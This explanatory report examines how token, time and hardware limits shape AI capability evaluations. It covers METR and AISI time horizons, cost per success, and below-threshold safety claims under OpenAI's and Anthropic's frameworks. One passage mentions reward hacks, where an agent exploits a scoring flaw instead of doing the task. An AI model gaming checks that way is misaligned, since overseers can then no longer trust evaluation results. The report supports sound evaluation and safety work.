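A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take a person two hours, not to how long the agent can work. METR reports that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks the agents complete. An agent with a two-hour horizon might finish one two-hour task in fifteen minutes and work on another all night without solving it.

An agent with a two-hour horizon may solve some two-hour tasks every time and fail others every time, rather than having a 50% chance on each. METR originally estimated GPT-5's horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third and had mixed results on the rest. An agent that could solve a task half the time would fail six runs in a row only 1.6% of the time, so most of the consistent failures are not bad luck.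 The agent may lack a skill that those tasks require, or the tasks may need more tokens than the cap allows.

Time-horizon estimates also depend on the field. METR found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that involve operating a computer by sight than for software and research tasks.

### The series up to November 2026

| Model | Year | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
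| GPT-2 | 2019 | 2 seconds | not given here |
| o3 | 2025 | 110 minutes | not given here |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2025 | 4 hours 49 minutes | 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2026 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

Kwa and colleagues found that the time horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and possibly faster since 2024. In January 2026, METR switched to a larger set of tasks and re-estimated the horizons of 14 models. Most of the new estimates fell within the earlier confidence intervals (METR, 2026).

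The intervals for the newest models are wide because METR had few long tasks. Cotra (2026) adds in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that METR often had to guess how long those tasks would take a person. In May, METR warned that its estimates above 16 hours were unreliable. A shortage of long tasks can also hide the effect of a token cap, because an agent that already solves nearly everything in the suite would gain little from a higher cap.

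METR published its next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update adds tasks that would take people far longer than the original ones, and tasks that are more open-ended. Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026) cites a report by The Information that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of such tasks is doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

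Models did worse on tasks that call for judgement. METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A horizon of a working week therefore applies to tasks like those in the suite, not to everything a researcher does in a week.

### Why a cap cuts off the longest tasks first

METR limits the tokens and time for each run, and checks afterwards whether the model had enough tokens. A cap barely affects the estimate if the horizon has already levelled off at a smaller budget. In METR's updated data, GPT-5's fitted horizon grows from about 30 seconds to about three and a half hours as the spending allowed per task rises, then flattens. Below $1, the growth comes mostly from tasks that take people less than 16 minutes. Above $10, the horizon grows from about two hours to its final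 level, mostly because of tasks that take people four to 16 hours. A $10 cap would therefore have lowered GPT-5's estimated horizon by more than an hour.

AISI compared the time humans need for each task with the fewest tokens any agent had used to solve it, across 211 of METR's software tasks and 78 of AISI's own hacking tasks. Longer tasks generally needed more tokens, though the minimum varied a lot among tasks of the same length. A fixed cap therefore stops most attempts at the longest tasks while leaving attempts at short ones unaffected.

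An invented agent shows what this does to the fit. Without a cap, it has a 50% horizon of eight hours and a β of 0.86. Now suppose a cap stops a growing share of the runs that would have succeeded:

| Task length for a person | Success without a cap | Successes that finish within the cap | Recorded success |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 15 minutes | 95% | 100% | 95% |
| 1 hour | 86% | 90% | 77% |
| 4 hours | 64% | 50% | 32% |
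| 16 hours | 36% | 10% | 4% |

If the evaluator counts the cut-off runs as failures and fits METR's curve to the last column, the 50% horizon is about 2 hours 15 minutes instead of eight hours. The 80% horizon falls less, from 96 minutes to about 53, because it depends more on short tasks that the cap barely affects. Recorded success rates also fall more steeply with task length, so the agent looks unable to do long tasks when it has often just run out of tokens.

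Leaving out the cut-off runs would cause the opposite error and make the agent look better than it is, because the remaining runs on long tasks would mostly be quick successes. A statistician might instead record each cut-off run as needing more than the cap, as with the unfinished exam answers discussed earlier. But the statistician can't assume that every run would eventually succeed, because some agents are stuck and would fail with any budget.

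AISI fits its curve to "token-censored" success rates. If it calculates these rates the way McFadyen and colleagues calculate their capability curves, it counts cut-off runs as failures in the fit, as in the example.

### What twenty times the budget did to AISI's estimates

In July 2026, AISI published 80% time horizons for its hacking tasks at budgets from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens. Moving from the smallest budget to the largest raised the horizon from roughly two hours to 14 hours for the best current models, and from about 40 minutes to about four hours for one recent model.

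The token budget also changes the measured speed of progress. AISI had previously estimated, using the 2.5-million-token cap, that horizons had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. For models released over the past year, the trend is about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. If horizons doubled every five months at the smaller budget, they would double about every three months at the larger one. They would then grow fourteenfold in a year rather than fivefold.

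The trend is steeper because newer models gain more from extra tokens. If every model's horizon had grown sevenfold, the trend line would have moved up without getting steeper. A fixed token cap can therefore understate how fast models are improving.

Forecasting from such a trend is also difficult because different curves can fit the same history. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* fits four reasonable models to METR's data equally well, but their forecasts differ greatly. AISI's results mean that forecasters must also choose a budget, since each budget produces its own history to extrapolate from.

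### How many more tokens does a longer task need?

If the horizon *H* grows as some power *e* of the budget *B*, AISI's two figures for the best models give

*e* = ln(14/2) / ln(50/2.5) = ln 7 / ln 20 ≈ 0.65.

Doubling the budget would then make the horizon about 1.6 times as long. The exponent is similar, 0.60, for the model whose horizon went from 40 minutes to four hours. Both exponents are rough because each comes from two rounded points on a curve. If the horizon at the smaller budget were two and a half hours rather than two, the exponent for the best models would be 0.58.

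AISI gives another exponent, between roughly 0.7 and 1.0, for the relation between human time and the tokens needed to solve a task. It looks close to 0.65 but runs in the opposite direction. The 0.65 describes how the horizon grows with the budget, while AISI's exponent describes how the tokens needed grow with human time. To compare them, one has to turn one of them round by taking its reciprocal:

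| Basis | Tokens grow as human time to the power | Human time grows as tokens to the power |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 80% horizons of the best models at two budgets | 1.54 | 0.65 |
| Cheapest successful runs | 0.7 to 1.0 | 1.0 to 1.4 |
| AISI's round figures, one minute to one hour | 1.7 | 0.6 |
| AISI's round figures, one hour to a 40-hour week | 1.9 | 0.5 |

Raising the token budget twentyfold lengthened the time horizon from two hours to 14. If the successful runs that used the fewest tokens determined the horizon, it would have risen to at least 40 hours. One reason for the gap is that the most token-efficient run for each task can come from any of the tested models, whereas an 80% horizon requires a single model to succeed reliably. Another is that the comparison of these runs includes only tasks that some agent solved. Long tasks may also require skills that a model lacks, and extra tokens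 wouldn't fix those failures.

The last two rows come from the same footnote as AISI's exponent. AISI writes there that an agent uses thousands of tokens on a one-minute task, millions on an hour-long task and billions on a week's work. Going from a minute to an hour multiplies the human time by 60 and the tokens by about 1,000, which implies an exponent of about 1.7 (ln 1,000 / ln 60). With an exponent of 1.0 or less, the tokens would increase at most 60 times, from thousands to hundreds of thousands at most. The conflict remains even with more favourable numbers, since going from 9,000 tokens to one million implies an exponent of 1.15.

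The round figures may describe typical runs and the exponent only those that used the fewest tokens, but AISI doesn't explain the difference. If an hour-long task needs a million tokens, a 40-hour task would need between 13 million and 40 million according to the fitted exponents, and about a billion according to the round figures. An evaluator who used the exponents to set a budget could stop nearly every run on the longer task too early and mistake the failures for a limit of the model.

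A single exponent may not hold for tasks of every length. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated horizons from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems using a flexible curve instead of a straight line. For AI systems, difficulty hardly increased between two-minute and 30-minute tasks, but outside that range it rose roughly in line with the logarithm of human time. Going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. A small gain from extra tokens could likewise raise the horizon much more within the two-to-30-minute range than outside it.

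### Are longer horizons bought with more spending?

If larger budgets lengthen horizons, some of the progress in METR's series might come from spending more on each task. The philosopher Toby Ord argued there is moderate evidence for this. He took METR's graph of horizon against spending, found the budget at which each model's horizon stopped growing, and divided that budget by the horizon. This cost per hour of human work appeared to rise exponentially from one leading model to the next. Progress that comes from higher spending would have to slow once agents cost as much as the people they replace.

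Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* separates two reasons an agent's cost per task can rise: the tasks are larger, or the agent spends a larger share of what a person would cost. If a person charges $100 an hour, an agent that does one-hour tasks for $3 each costs 3% as much as a person. A successor that does four-hour tasks for $12 each costs four times as much per task, but still 3% as much as a person. If it needs $48 per task instead, it costs 12% as much. Redwood Research uses "inference scaling" only for gains that come from spending a larger share of the human cost. Those gains run out as the share approaches 100%, while gains from doing larger tasks at the same share can continue.

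Redwood Research expects a given model to handle longer tasks at a constant share of the human cost up to some point, after which each further gain costs more. It suggests that beyond that point, eight times the compute might double the horizon in fields where answers are easy to check. Its charts use invented data, and it only suspects that most progress during 2025 didn't depend on spending a larger share of the human cost, with exceptions such as the gold-medal results at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

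METR's records of individual runs are better evidence. Near each leading model's 50% horizon, successful runs have typically cost about 3% of what a person would charge for the same task, and this share hasn't risen as horizons have grown. When the evaluator counts only successes that cost less than a set fraction of the human price, the horizon grows almost as fast as it does without a limit. It still doubles every 3.0 to 3.3 months with limits from 1/4 to 1/32 of that price.

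These records also show that Ord's calculation overstates the cost of an hour of work. GPT-5's median cost for solving a task of one to two hours was $1.29, but its overall horizon reaches that range only when the spending limit per task is above $10. Part of that larger budget goes to successes on much longer tasks, which raise the fitted curve. Ord's method divides the whole budget by the shorter 50% horizon.

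The 3% figure is biased because it covers only successful runs, and an agent is more likely to succeed on tasks that happen to be cheap. At the 50% horizon, about half the runs fail. If failures cost as much as successes, each success costs about 6% of the human price, and more if a person has to identify the successful run. Including failed runs raises the typical cost for several reasoning models but still produces no upward trend. The reply to Ord therefore holds up fairly well for METR's tasks, even if 3% is too low.

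AISI's larger budget involves some inference scaling in Redwood Research's sense. At 2.5 million tokens and a two-hour horizon, the cap allows 1.25 million tokens per hour of human work. At 50 million tokens and 14 hours, it allows about 3.6 million, nearly three times as much. But AISI's most expensive runs at the larger budget still cost under $60, far less than the $1,400 that an expert charging $100 an hour would cost for 14 hours.

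Time horizons doubled every 4.7 months under AISI's smaller budget, which stayed at 2.5 million tokens. A larger budget therefore can't explain that progress, though newer models may have used more of the same budget. Higher token use explains a large part of the difference between AISI's two estimates for the same models, but it isn't needed to explain most of the improvement from one model to the next.

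### Counting the people who failed

The human completion times used to estimate time horizons raise the same problem as an agent's failure under a cap, because a failed attempt can reflect either inability or lack of opportunity. In the original study, people succeeded in 286 of 558 attempts at the longer tasks. METR excluded the failed attempts when it calculated how long each task takes.

Suppose one person finishes a task in an hour, another finishes in four hours, and a third gives up after eight. METR would rate it as a two-hour task, the geometric mean of the two successful times. The third attempt suggests that the task can take longer than eight hours. Even if we count it as a success at eight hours, the mean rises to 3.2 hours. Because horizons are measured in human time, rating tasks as longer gives every model a longer horizon.

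Kwa and colleagues excluded the failed human attempts because some people lacked the right expertise and others gave up for unclear reasons, perhaps boredom or interruptions. The payment scheme also encouraged people to guess or give up early and move on to a task where they expected to earn more. When the researchers calculated the human time horizon the same way as the agents', they got only about 1.5 hours, though METR paid people for up to eight hours per task. Kwa and colleagues consider that figure artificially low, and it doesn't show that skilled professionals can't usually do a three-hour task.

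ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, put the failed attempts back in and accounted for the uncertainty from having only a few attempts per task. Including the failures raised models' horizons by 28% to 47%, and including the uncertainty in human times made the confidence intervals 14% wider. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version. This makes sense because if every task turns out to be 40% longer, every model's horizon grows by 40% and the ratio between any two models stays the same.

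The choice of people to time can matter more than how their failures are treated. ErnestScribbler calculates that a systematic error as large as the usual difference between individuals would move horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Kwa and colleagues found even larger differences on a few real repairs to METR's own code, where contractors took five to 18 times as long as the people who maintained it. One repair took a maintainer five minutes and a contractor 81. A horizon of several hours is therefore closer to what a new hire could do in that time than to what someone who knows the project well could do.

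Errors in human times would affect the doubling time only if they differed between short and long tasks. METR may have given the hardest tasks to its strongest people, which would make those tasks look shorter than they are for a typical professional. Because the newest models' horizons depend most on long tasks, those horizons would then be too low compared with older models' horizons, and real progress would be faster than the published trend. ErnestScribbler couldn't test whether METR assigned tasks this way and has asked it for the necessary data.

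## How evaluators check whether a run ran out of budget, and how they report results

A time-horizon estimate is also inaccurate if agents fail for reasons other than inability, so METR inspects its runs before publishing an estimate. It launches about 1,000 runs and restarts those that break. It then looks for reward hacks, in which an agent exploits a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task, and checks whether the model had enough tokens. The runs alone would take about a day if nothing broke, but the whole process takes at least one to two weeks.

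### Checking a failed run

The quickest check is whether a limit ended the run, which the software usually records. When a model writes a single response, the provider reports whether the model finished or reached its maximum length. *Who Thinks Best Depends on How Long You Let Them* (Guedes de Souza and Panisson, 2026) used this record to separate unfinished answers from wrong ones. A limit of 4,096 tokens cut off Qwen-3 32B on 59.7% of graduate-level science questions, but LLaMA-3.3 70B on only 0.5%. Most of Qwen-3's failures were therefore unfinished answers, while nearly all of LLaMA's were mistakes.

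If a limit did end the run, the evaluator can check whether the agent was still making progress, using past runs on the same benchmark as a guide. McFadyen and colleagues found that agents made 90% of their gains from resubmitting within the first three or four submissions on FrontierMath, HealthBench and SWE-Bench Pro, but needed 12 or 13 on Humanity's Last Exam. An agent that runs out of tokens after ten wrong answers was therefore probably stuck if it was working on one of the first three benchmarks, but might still have succeeded on Humanity's Last Exam.

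If the agent stopped by itself with budget left, a larger limit alone wouldn't have helped. The evaluator can make it continue, as PaperBench did by removing o1's option to stop.

A machine fault can also end a run. McFadyen and colleagues repeated every run in which a single call to the model took more than 90 minutes, so these faults don't appear in their results. Sometimes evaluators can't repeat a run. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI tested o3 and o4-mini on only 477 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified because of infrastructure trouble. If a model solves 70% of those 477, counting the other 23 as failures would lower its score to 67%.

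A run can also fail because the task is faulty. When METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, it read many failed runs and found seven problematic tasks. Some assumed tools that the agent didn't have, and others had ambiguous instructions. Excluding those seven raised the model's 50% horizon from 2 hours 42 minutes to 3 hours 28 minutes. GPT-5's horizon also rose by about 28%, which would take it from 2 hours 17 minutes to about 2 hours 55 minutes, so the comparison between the two models hardly changes. METR calls this way of finding faulty tasks highly biased because it checked only failed runs, so the higher figures are probably too high.

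A shortage of tokens seems to have mattered less. METR gave GPT-5.1-Codex-Max 32 million tokens per run, more than in any of its earlier evaluations, and saw only modest gains beyond 5 million. It also estimated a time horizon of less than an hour using OpenAI's Codex scaffold on a slightly different set of tasks. The model's remaining failures are therefore fairly good evidence of inability, apart from those on faulty tasks.

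### Memory and processors as hidden limits

A coding agent works inside a virtual machine or container, and its success can depend on how much memory and processing power the evaluator provides. Anthropic's *Quantifying Infrastructure Noise in Agentic Coding Evals* (February 2026) reports that scores on Terminal-Bench 2.0 differed by 6 percentage points between the setups with the most and the fewest resources. That is more than the gap between the top models on many leaderboards.

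Anthropic compared six setups, and according to ZenML's *Infrastructure Noise in Agentic Coding Evaluations* (2026), allowing up to three times the resources a task specified mainly prevented crashes. Resources beyond that let agents solve tasks they had previously failed. An agent that starts by installing large software libraries may run out of memory before it writes any of its solution, while one that writes the mathematics from scratch needs little memory. The same limit can therefore stop one model without affecting another. The effect also depends on the benchmark. On SWE-bench, where tasks need less memory, five times the usual amount raised scores by only 1.54 points. Time limits also affected the results in some setups.

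Terminal-Bench's developers used Anthropic's method to set the limits for version 4.0. They first ran the tasks with far more resources than the tasks needed, then chose a lower setting that didn't change the scores. Every task now has a time limit of eight hours, which leading models rarely reach. Claude Sonnet 5 sometimes reached it, and also exceeded the maximum length of a single response. It used 21.6 billion tokens on the benchmark, compared with 6.5 billion for Claude Opus 5.

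Faulty tasks can distort scores even more than hardware does. In *Benchmarks as Software*, Buchanan, Linderman and Re found defects in 28 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0. Fixing them raised the scores of 19 agents by up to 12 points but barely changed the agents' ranking.

### Is the score still rising at the cap?

Checks on single runs don't show whether a larger budget would raise the score of the whole benchmark. McFadyen and colleagues test this by looking at the last doubling of the budget. If *y*(*B*) is the score at budget *B*, in percentage points, they calculate

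*g* = [*y*(cap) − *y*(cap/2)] / log₁₀ 2.

Dividing by log₁₀ 2 (about 0.301) converts the gain from one doubling into the gain a tenfold increase would bring at the same rate. They call growth weak if *g* is below one point, or about 0.3 points over the last doubling.

Here is how the test would work for an invented agent at four possible caps:

| Cap (tokens) | Score at half the cap | Score at the cap | *g* | Result |
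| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 million | 48.0% | 49.5% | 5.0 | Still growing |
| 20 million | 49.5% | 49.6% | 0.3 | Weak growth |
| 40 million | 49.6% | 53.6% | 13.3 | Still growing |
| 80 million | 53.6% | 53.8% | 0.7 | Weak growth |

An evaluator who stopped at 20 million tokens would conclude that the agent's score had levelled off, just before it rose by four points. This could happen if most tasks take less than 10 million tokens and a few take more than 20 million. The flat stretch can be much longer on a single long task. On The Last Ones, AISI's simulated attack, a curve that counts only complete attacks would stay at zero at every cap below 30 million tokens.

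Chance also affects the result. McFadyen and colleagues drew most of their curves from about 500 runs. If one of 500 runs first succeeds during the last doubling, the score rises by 0.2 points and *g* is 0.7, which counts as weak growth. A second such run raises *g* to 1.3, and the model then counts as still improving. On FrontierMath, where each curve came from only 60 runs, a single late success gives a *g* of 5.5. This sensitivity may be why the test showed no clear pattern on SWE-Bench Pro, where Claude Opus 4.5 was still improving only without feedback and Opus 4.6 only with it.

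### Agents that plan around their limit

Evaluators can use one long run to estimate scores at smaller budgets only if a smaller cap wouldn't have changed what the agent did. METR warns that a smaller cap might change the agent's behavior, just as a person plans a job differently with a day to finish it than with a week.

Suppose an agent knows it has 10 million tokens. It spends the first three million reading the code and testing ideas, and solves the task after six million. The evaluator's curve then shows a failure at two million tokens. But if the agent had known it had only two million, it might have skipped the reading and written a quick solution that worked. In that case, the curve would make the agent look worse at small budgets than it is, and exaggerate how much the extra tokens helped.

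In METR's curves, some models' scores jump at the point where the scaffold reminds agents, which have almost run out of tokens, to submit their work. With a smaller cap, the reminder would have come sooner, and the jump probably would have too. METR thinks evaluators should ideally tell agents their budget and how they will be scored, but it doesn't know how much difference this makes in practice.

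An evaluator can test the effect of a smaller cap by imposing it on some runs, though a fair comparison takes many runs. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026), which analyses 60,000 agent runs, cautions that a rise in score from 31% to 33% based on one run per task may be luck.

Guedes de Souza and Panisson ran their models separately at seven limits, from 64 to 4,096 tokens. Depending on the model and benchmark, 3% to 19% of questions had a correct, finished answer at one limit and a wrong one at a higher limit. They attribute these reversals to overthinking. But they used settings meant to make a model write the same text every time. If those settings worked and the limit only cut the text off, an answer that finished within 1,024 tokens should be identical under a limit of 2,048. Small inconsistencies in how the provider ran the models seem a more likely cause. That would also explain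 why, for 86% to 94% of the affected questions, reversals occurred in only one of the four models.

### How large a budget, and how many runs

AISI is working on "minimum informative budgets", which it plans to find by checking whether a model's reach, the share of tasks it can solve, has stopped rising with more compute. Reach is a better guide than the average score, which can keep rising because the model is solving the same tasks more reliably. A flat stretch can still mislead, and a budget large enough for one model may be too small for its successor.

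Testing several large budgets is expensive, so evaluators also need to avoid unnecessary runs. In August 2026, AISI released optstop, a tool that determines when to stop repeating tasks, without cutting any single run short. According to AISI's *Optimal stopping*, the tool tracks the range in which a model's true score probably lies, both for each task and for groups of tasks. It stops when the range is narrow enough or when more runs no longer change it. Otherwise, the evaluation continues to its planned end.

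Stopping early is risky when successes are rare, because a single success may be what the evaluator is looking for. The tool therefore requires more data when the estimated success rate is below 1%. AISI tested it on an evaluation with 2,000 attempts, ten at each of 200 questions. Across nine test conditions, the tool used between 60 and 860 attempts, which is 57% to 97% fewer, and the conclusions matched those from the full set. The reduction is smaller when an evaluation plans only a few runs per task.

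The tool makes a score more precise at the chosen budget but can't show whether that budget is large enough. If the cap is too small for every task, every run will fail, and more runs will only confirm a score near zero. For hard agent tasks, the main benefit is that the evaluator can use the resources it saves for longer runs.

### Ways to report the result

In its review of capability measures, METR describes several ways to summarise how an agent's score depends on spending. Two invented agents show how much the choice of summary matters. Agent A scores 30% at $1 per task, 45% at $10 and 46% at $100. Agent B scores 15%, 40% and 65% at the same costs. Between these points, their scores rise steadily with the logarithm of cost.

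| Way of reporting | Agent A | Agent B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Score at a fixed cost of $10 | 45% | 40% |
| Score at the plateau | About 46% | No plateau up to $100 |
| Cost of reaching 40% | About $5 | $10 |
| Cost of reaching 60% | Not reached | About $63 |
| Gain from a tenfold increase above $10 | 1 point | 25 points |

The score at a fixed cost is the usual measure, and METR considers it good enough if scores level off early. Here it would hide B's much higher score at $100. Reporting the score at the plateau avoids choosing a cost, but an agent that keeps improving has no plateau. The cost of reaching a fixed score is useful for tracking how quickly AI gets cheaper, but it can't show how much harder a task the newer agent can do unless older agents never reached that score.

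The whole curve contains all of these figures and also shows that A is better below about $16 per task and B is better above it. A reader who knows what a solved task is worth can also calculate the profit. If each solved task is worth $50, A earns at most about $16 per attempt after costs and B at most about $11. If each is worth $1,000, A earns at most $440, while B earns $550 with a budget of $100 per task and might earn more with a larger one.

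### Cost per success

For tasks that someone can attempt repeatedly, Irregular's *When Success Rates Mislead* recommends reporting the cost per success, which is the total cost of all runs divided by the number of successes. On one cryptography challenge, a model succeeded in 1.7% of runs, and the average run cost $3.81, so the cost per success was $3.81 / 0.017, or $224. The successful runs cost $2.87 on average, because a run ends when the agent succeeds, while many failures continue to the limit.

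The $224 is an average. Someone who spends exactly that much can make about 59 attempts, which gives a 64% chance of at least one success. The estimate can also be very uncertain when successes are rare. On another challenge, the model succeeded in 4.16% of runs at $40.18 each, for a cost per success of $965. That rate would fit one success in 24 runs. If that was the count, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.1% to 21%, and the cost per success from about $190 to $38,000.

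When no run succeeds, the cost per success has no finite estimate, so Irregular wants evaluators to state how much they spent before giving up. It contrasts a task that remains unsolved after $10,000 with one that the evaluator abandoned after $2. After *n* failures in a row, the success rate is below 3/*n* with 95% confidence, so the cost per success is probably at least a third of the total spent. That lower limit is about $3,300 for the first task and 70 cents for the second, and we can infer almost nothing about the model's ability from a limit as low as 70 cents.

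The cost per success also depends on the limit for each run. Suppose an agent makes 100 attempts at a set of tasks. Five would succeed at a cost of $4 each, 15 at $8 each and two at $30 each. The other 78 would never succeed.

| Limit per run | Successes | Total cost | Cost per success |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $2 | 0 | $200 | No finite estimate |
| $5 | 5 | $495 | $99 |
| $10 | 20 | $940 | $47 |
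| $40 | 22 | $3,320 | $151 |

The cost per success falls and then rises as the limit increases, because the evaluator pays for runs that have no time to succeed when the limit is very low, and mostly for runs that will never succeed when it is very high. AISI and Irregular found the same pattern on their difficult hacking challenges, and AISI suggests using the lowest point to choose a budget.

The budget with the lowest cost per success isn't always the best one for measuring ability. In the example, that budget is $10, but the two successes at $30 might be the only ones on the hardest task, in which case an evaluator who chose the $10 limit would record that task as unsolved. Calculating the cost per success separately for each task would reduce this problem but require more runs.

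Cost per success is also less useful when a failed attempt has serious consequences. Irregular gives the example of a state-backed attacker who must avoid detection. For that attacker, a high chance of success in the first few attempts may matter more than a low average cost.

### When the ranking depends on the budget

Guedes de Souza and Panisson tested four openly available models and found that the leader changed with the token limit on all three benchmarks:

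| Token limit | School mathematics | Competition mathematics | Graduate-level science |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 256 | LLaMA-3.3 70B (62%) | LLaMA-3.3 70B (21%) | LLaMA-3 8B (7%) |
| 512 | GPT-OSS 20B (79%) | LLaMA-3.3 70B (49%) | LLaMA-3 8B (21%) |
| 1,024 | GPT-OSS 20B (92%) | LLaMA-3.3 70B (63%) | LLaMA-3.3 70B (41%) |
| 4,096 | GPT-OSS 20B (95%) | GPT-OSS 20B (71%) | GPT-OSS 20B (51%) |

The change is clearest in school mathematics, where LLaMA-3.3 70B had a large lead over GPT-OSS 20B at 256 tokens, but GPT-OSS 20B was well ahead of all the others at 1,024 tokens. GPT-OSS 20B's narrow leads on the other two benchmarks at 4,096 tokens could be due to chance.

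Some of these rankings mainly reflect which model finishes its answers. In competition mathematics at 4,096 tokens, GPT-OSS 20B scored highest overall, but Qwen-3 32B was best on the questions that all four models finished, with 86.7%. Guedes de Souza and Panisson consider both comparisons legitimate, since the first measures which models can answer within the limit and the second measures which can answer when given enough tokens. The second comparison is imperfect because the questions that every model finishes tend to be easier. The models were small and the limits were far below what agents use, so the study doesn't show how often the rankings of leading agents would change.

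Measuring the budget in money instead of tokens can also change which models look best. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) compares models by their Pareto frontier, the set of models that no other model beats on both cost and accuracy. Claude Opus 4.1 was on the frontier in three of eight benchmarks when tokens were used in place of cost, but in only one when cost was used. The most expensive model was on the cost frontier in just one of nine benchmarks, so a cheaper model was often at least as accurate.

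### Controlling costs or allowing large budgets

*AI Agents That Matter* (Kapoor et al., 2024) argues that evaluators should control for cost when they compare agents. It points out that simply retrying can keep raising accuracy. The accuracy of AlphaCode, a programming system, rose from almost 0% with one attempt to over 15% with 1,000 attempts and over 30% with a million. A complicated agent may therefore beat a simple one only because it makes more calls to the model.

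One recommendation is to plot accuracy against cost and require a new agent to beat mixtures of existing agents too. Suppose one agent scores 40% at $1 per task and another scores 80% at $5. Choosing between them by coin toss for each task averages 60% at $3. A new agent that scores 55% at $3 isn't an improvement, even though neither existing agent is both cheaper and more accurate than it.

AISI wants evaluators to allow much larger budgets. It argues that a model with a 5% success rate at two million tokens might reach 30% at 50 million, and that people making safety decisions need to know the higher figure. It also notes that falling prices will make large budgets affordable to more people.

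The two positions conflict only if an evaluator has to publish a single score. Kapoor and colleagues want to know whether an agent's design is worth its cost, while AISI wants to know what a model can do with a large budget. An evaluator can answer both questions by plotting score against cost up to large budgets. The large-budget runs are expensive, though, and most comparisons of agent designs don't need them.

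Many published results don't include the limits that applied. McFadyen and colleagues examined 61 sources reporting results on their five main benchmarks, including papers, developers' announcements and leaderboards. They found no token budget in 69% of the sources, no time limit in 77% and no turn limit in 93%. More than half didn't give the number of runs per task. Some of these evaluations may not have limited tokens, time or turns, but readers can't tell whether there was no limit or the evaluator didn't report it.

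## What budgets mean for claims that a model is below a danger threshold

Missing budgets matter most when an evaluation's result determines how carefully a company has to guard a model. Leading developers set danger thresholds, which are capability levels that require stronger safeguards. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two levels in each field it tracks. A model that reaches "High" needs safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development.

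OpenAI first runs automated tests with pass marks that it sets in advance. If a model stays below them, an internal Safety Advisory Group may conclude that it hasn't crossed the threshold and recommend no further action. The reasoning behind such a conclusion has four steps:

1. The model failed the tests for a dangerous ability.
2. A model with that ability would have passed.
3. So the model lacks the ability.
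4. Lighter safeguards are enough for a model that lacks it.

The budget affects step 2. AISI gives the example of a model with a 5% success rate at two million tokens and 30% at 50 million. With a pass mark of 20%, the model would be below the danger threshold at the smaller budget and above it at the larger one.

A 5% success rate also understates the risk if an attacker can try again. A budget of fifty million tokens is enough for 25 runs of two million, which gives a 72% chance of at least one success, compared with 30% for a single run that uses the whole budget. This assumes that the attacker can recognise a success, doesn't get caught after a failure and has the same 5% chance on every task.

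### What developers require of their own tests

OpenAI wants its tests to approximate what the adversary in its threat model could get out of a system. Testers use the "highest-capability tier of system settings", the "best presently-available scaffolds" and a version of the model that almost never refuses. The rules on evaluation don't set a budget in tokens, hours or dollars, so a tester could use all three and still stop every run at 2.5 million tokens.

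OpenAI concedes that step 2 can fail. It regards any single round of elicitation as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling", because scaffolds and other techniques keep improving. It accounts for this uncertainty when it assesses a model, but its evaluation rules don't include a minimum margin by which a model must stay below a pass mark.

The July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* doesn't set an evaluation budget either. The first version, from 2023, called for using 1% of compute for elicitation and for a sixfold buffer between current models and a threshold. In October 2024, Anthropic replaced these numbers with general requirements to match the effort it expects from adversaries and to estimate informally how further scaling would change the results. It explained that specific methods can quickly go out of date and that the science of evaluation wasn't mature enough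 to determine how large a buffer should be.

Anthropic had also struggled to meet the more specific rules. In its history of the policy, Anthropic (2026) acknowledges that some early evaluations left out basic techniques such as best-of-N, where the evaluator samples several answers and keeps the best. The tests in one field weren't designed to establish the sixfold buffer. Anthropic thought it unlikely that it had seriously underestimated its models, but best-of-N uses a larger parallel budget, which can raise a low score a lot.

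Anthropic's current policy includes resources in its threshold definitions. Its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons concerns what a well-resourced team could do with the model, such as one with "millions of dollars available". Models can cross its threshold for automated AI research in two ways, one of which is being able to replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers "at competitive costs", which Anthropic defines as within a factor of five. A model meets OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement if, for several months, it produces a new generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024.

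In these cases, the limit is part of the ability, as the four minutes are in a four-minute mile. A model that could do all of Anthropic's research, but at ten times the cost of Anthropic's staff, wouldn't meet the cost condition. An evaluator who ignored cost would be testing for a different threshold.

A European Union code of practice details what the AI Act requires of the most advanced models. The code obliges developers to account for inference compute, according to *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (Ord, 2025). Ord argues that regulators can't rely on how a model performs without reasoning tokens if people could use it with many.

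### Findings below and above a threshold

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) concludes that none of the three GPT-5.6 models reaches High in AI self-improvement, which is a typical below-threshold claim. OpenAI treats all three as High in cybersecurity and in biological and chemical risk. Under the 2025 framework, the self-improvement conclusion has little practical effect, because a High rating in that category requires stronger security controls that the other two High ratings already require.

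A mistaken finding that a model is below Critical would matter much more than a mistaken finding that GPT-5.6 is below High in self-improvement, because the framework requires OpenAI to halt further development of a Critical model until it has specified adequate safeguards. It therefore makes sense to give tests for Critical a far larger budget.

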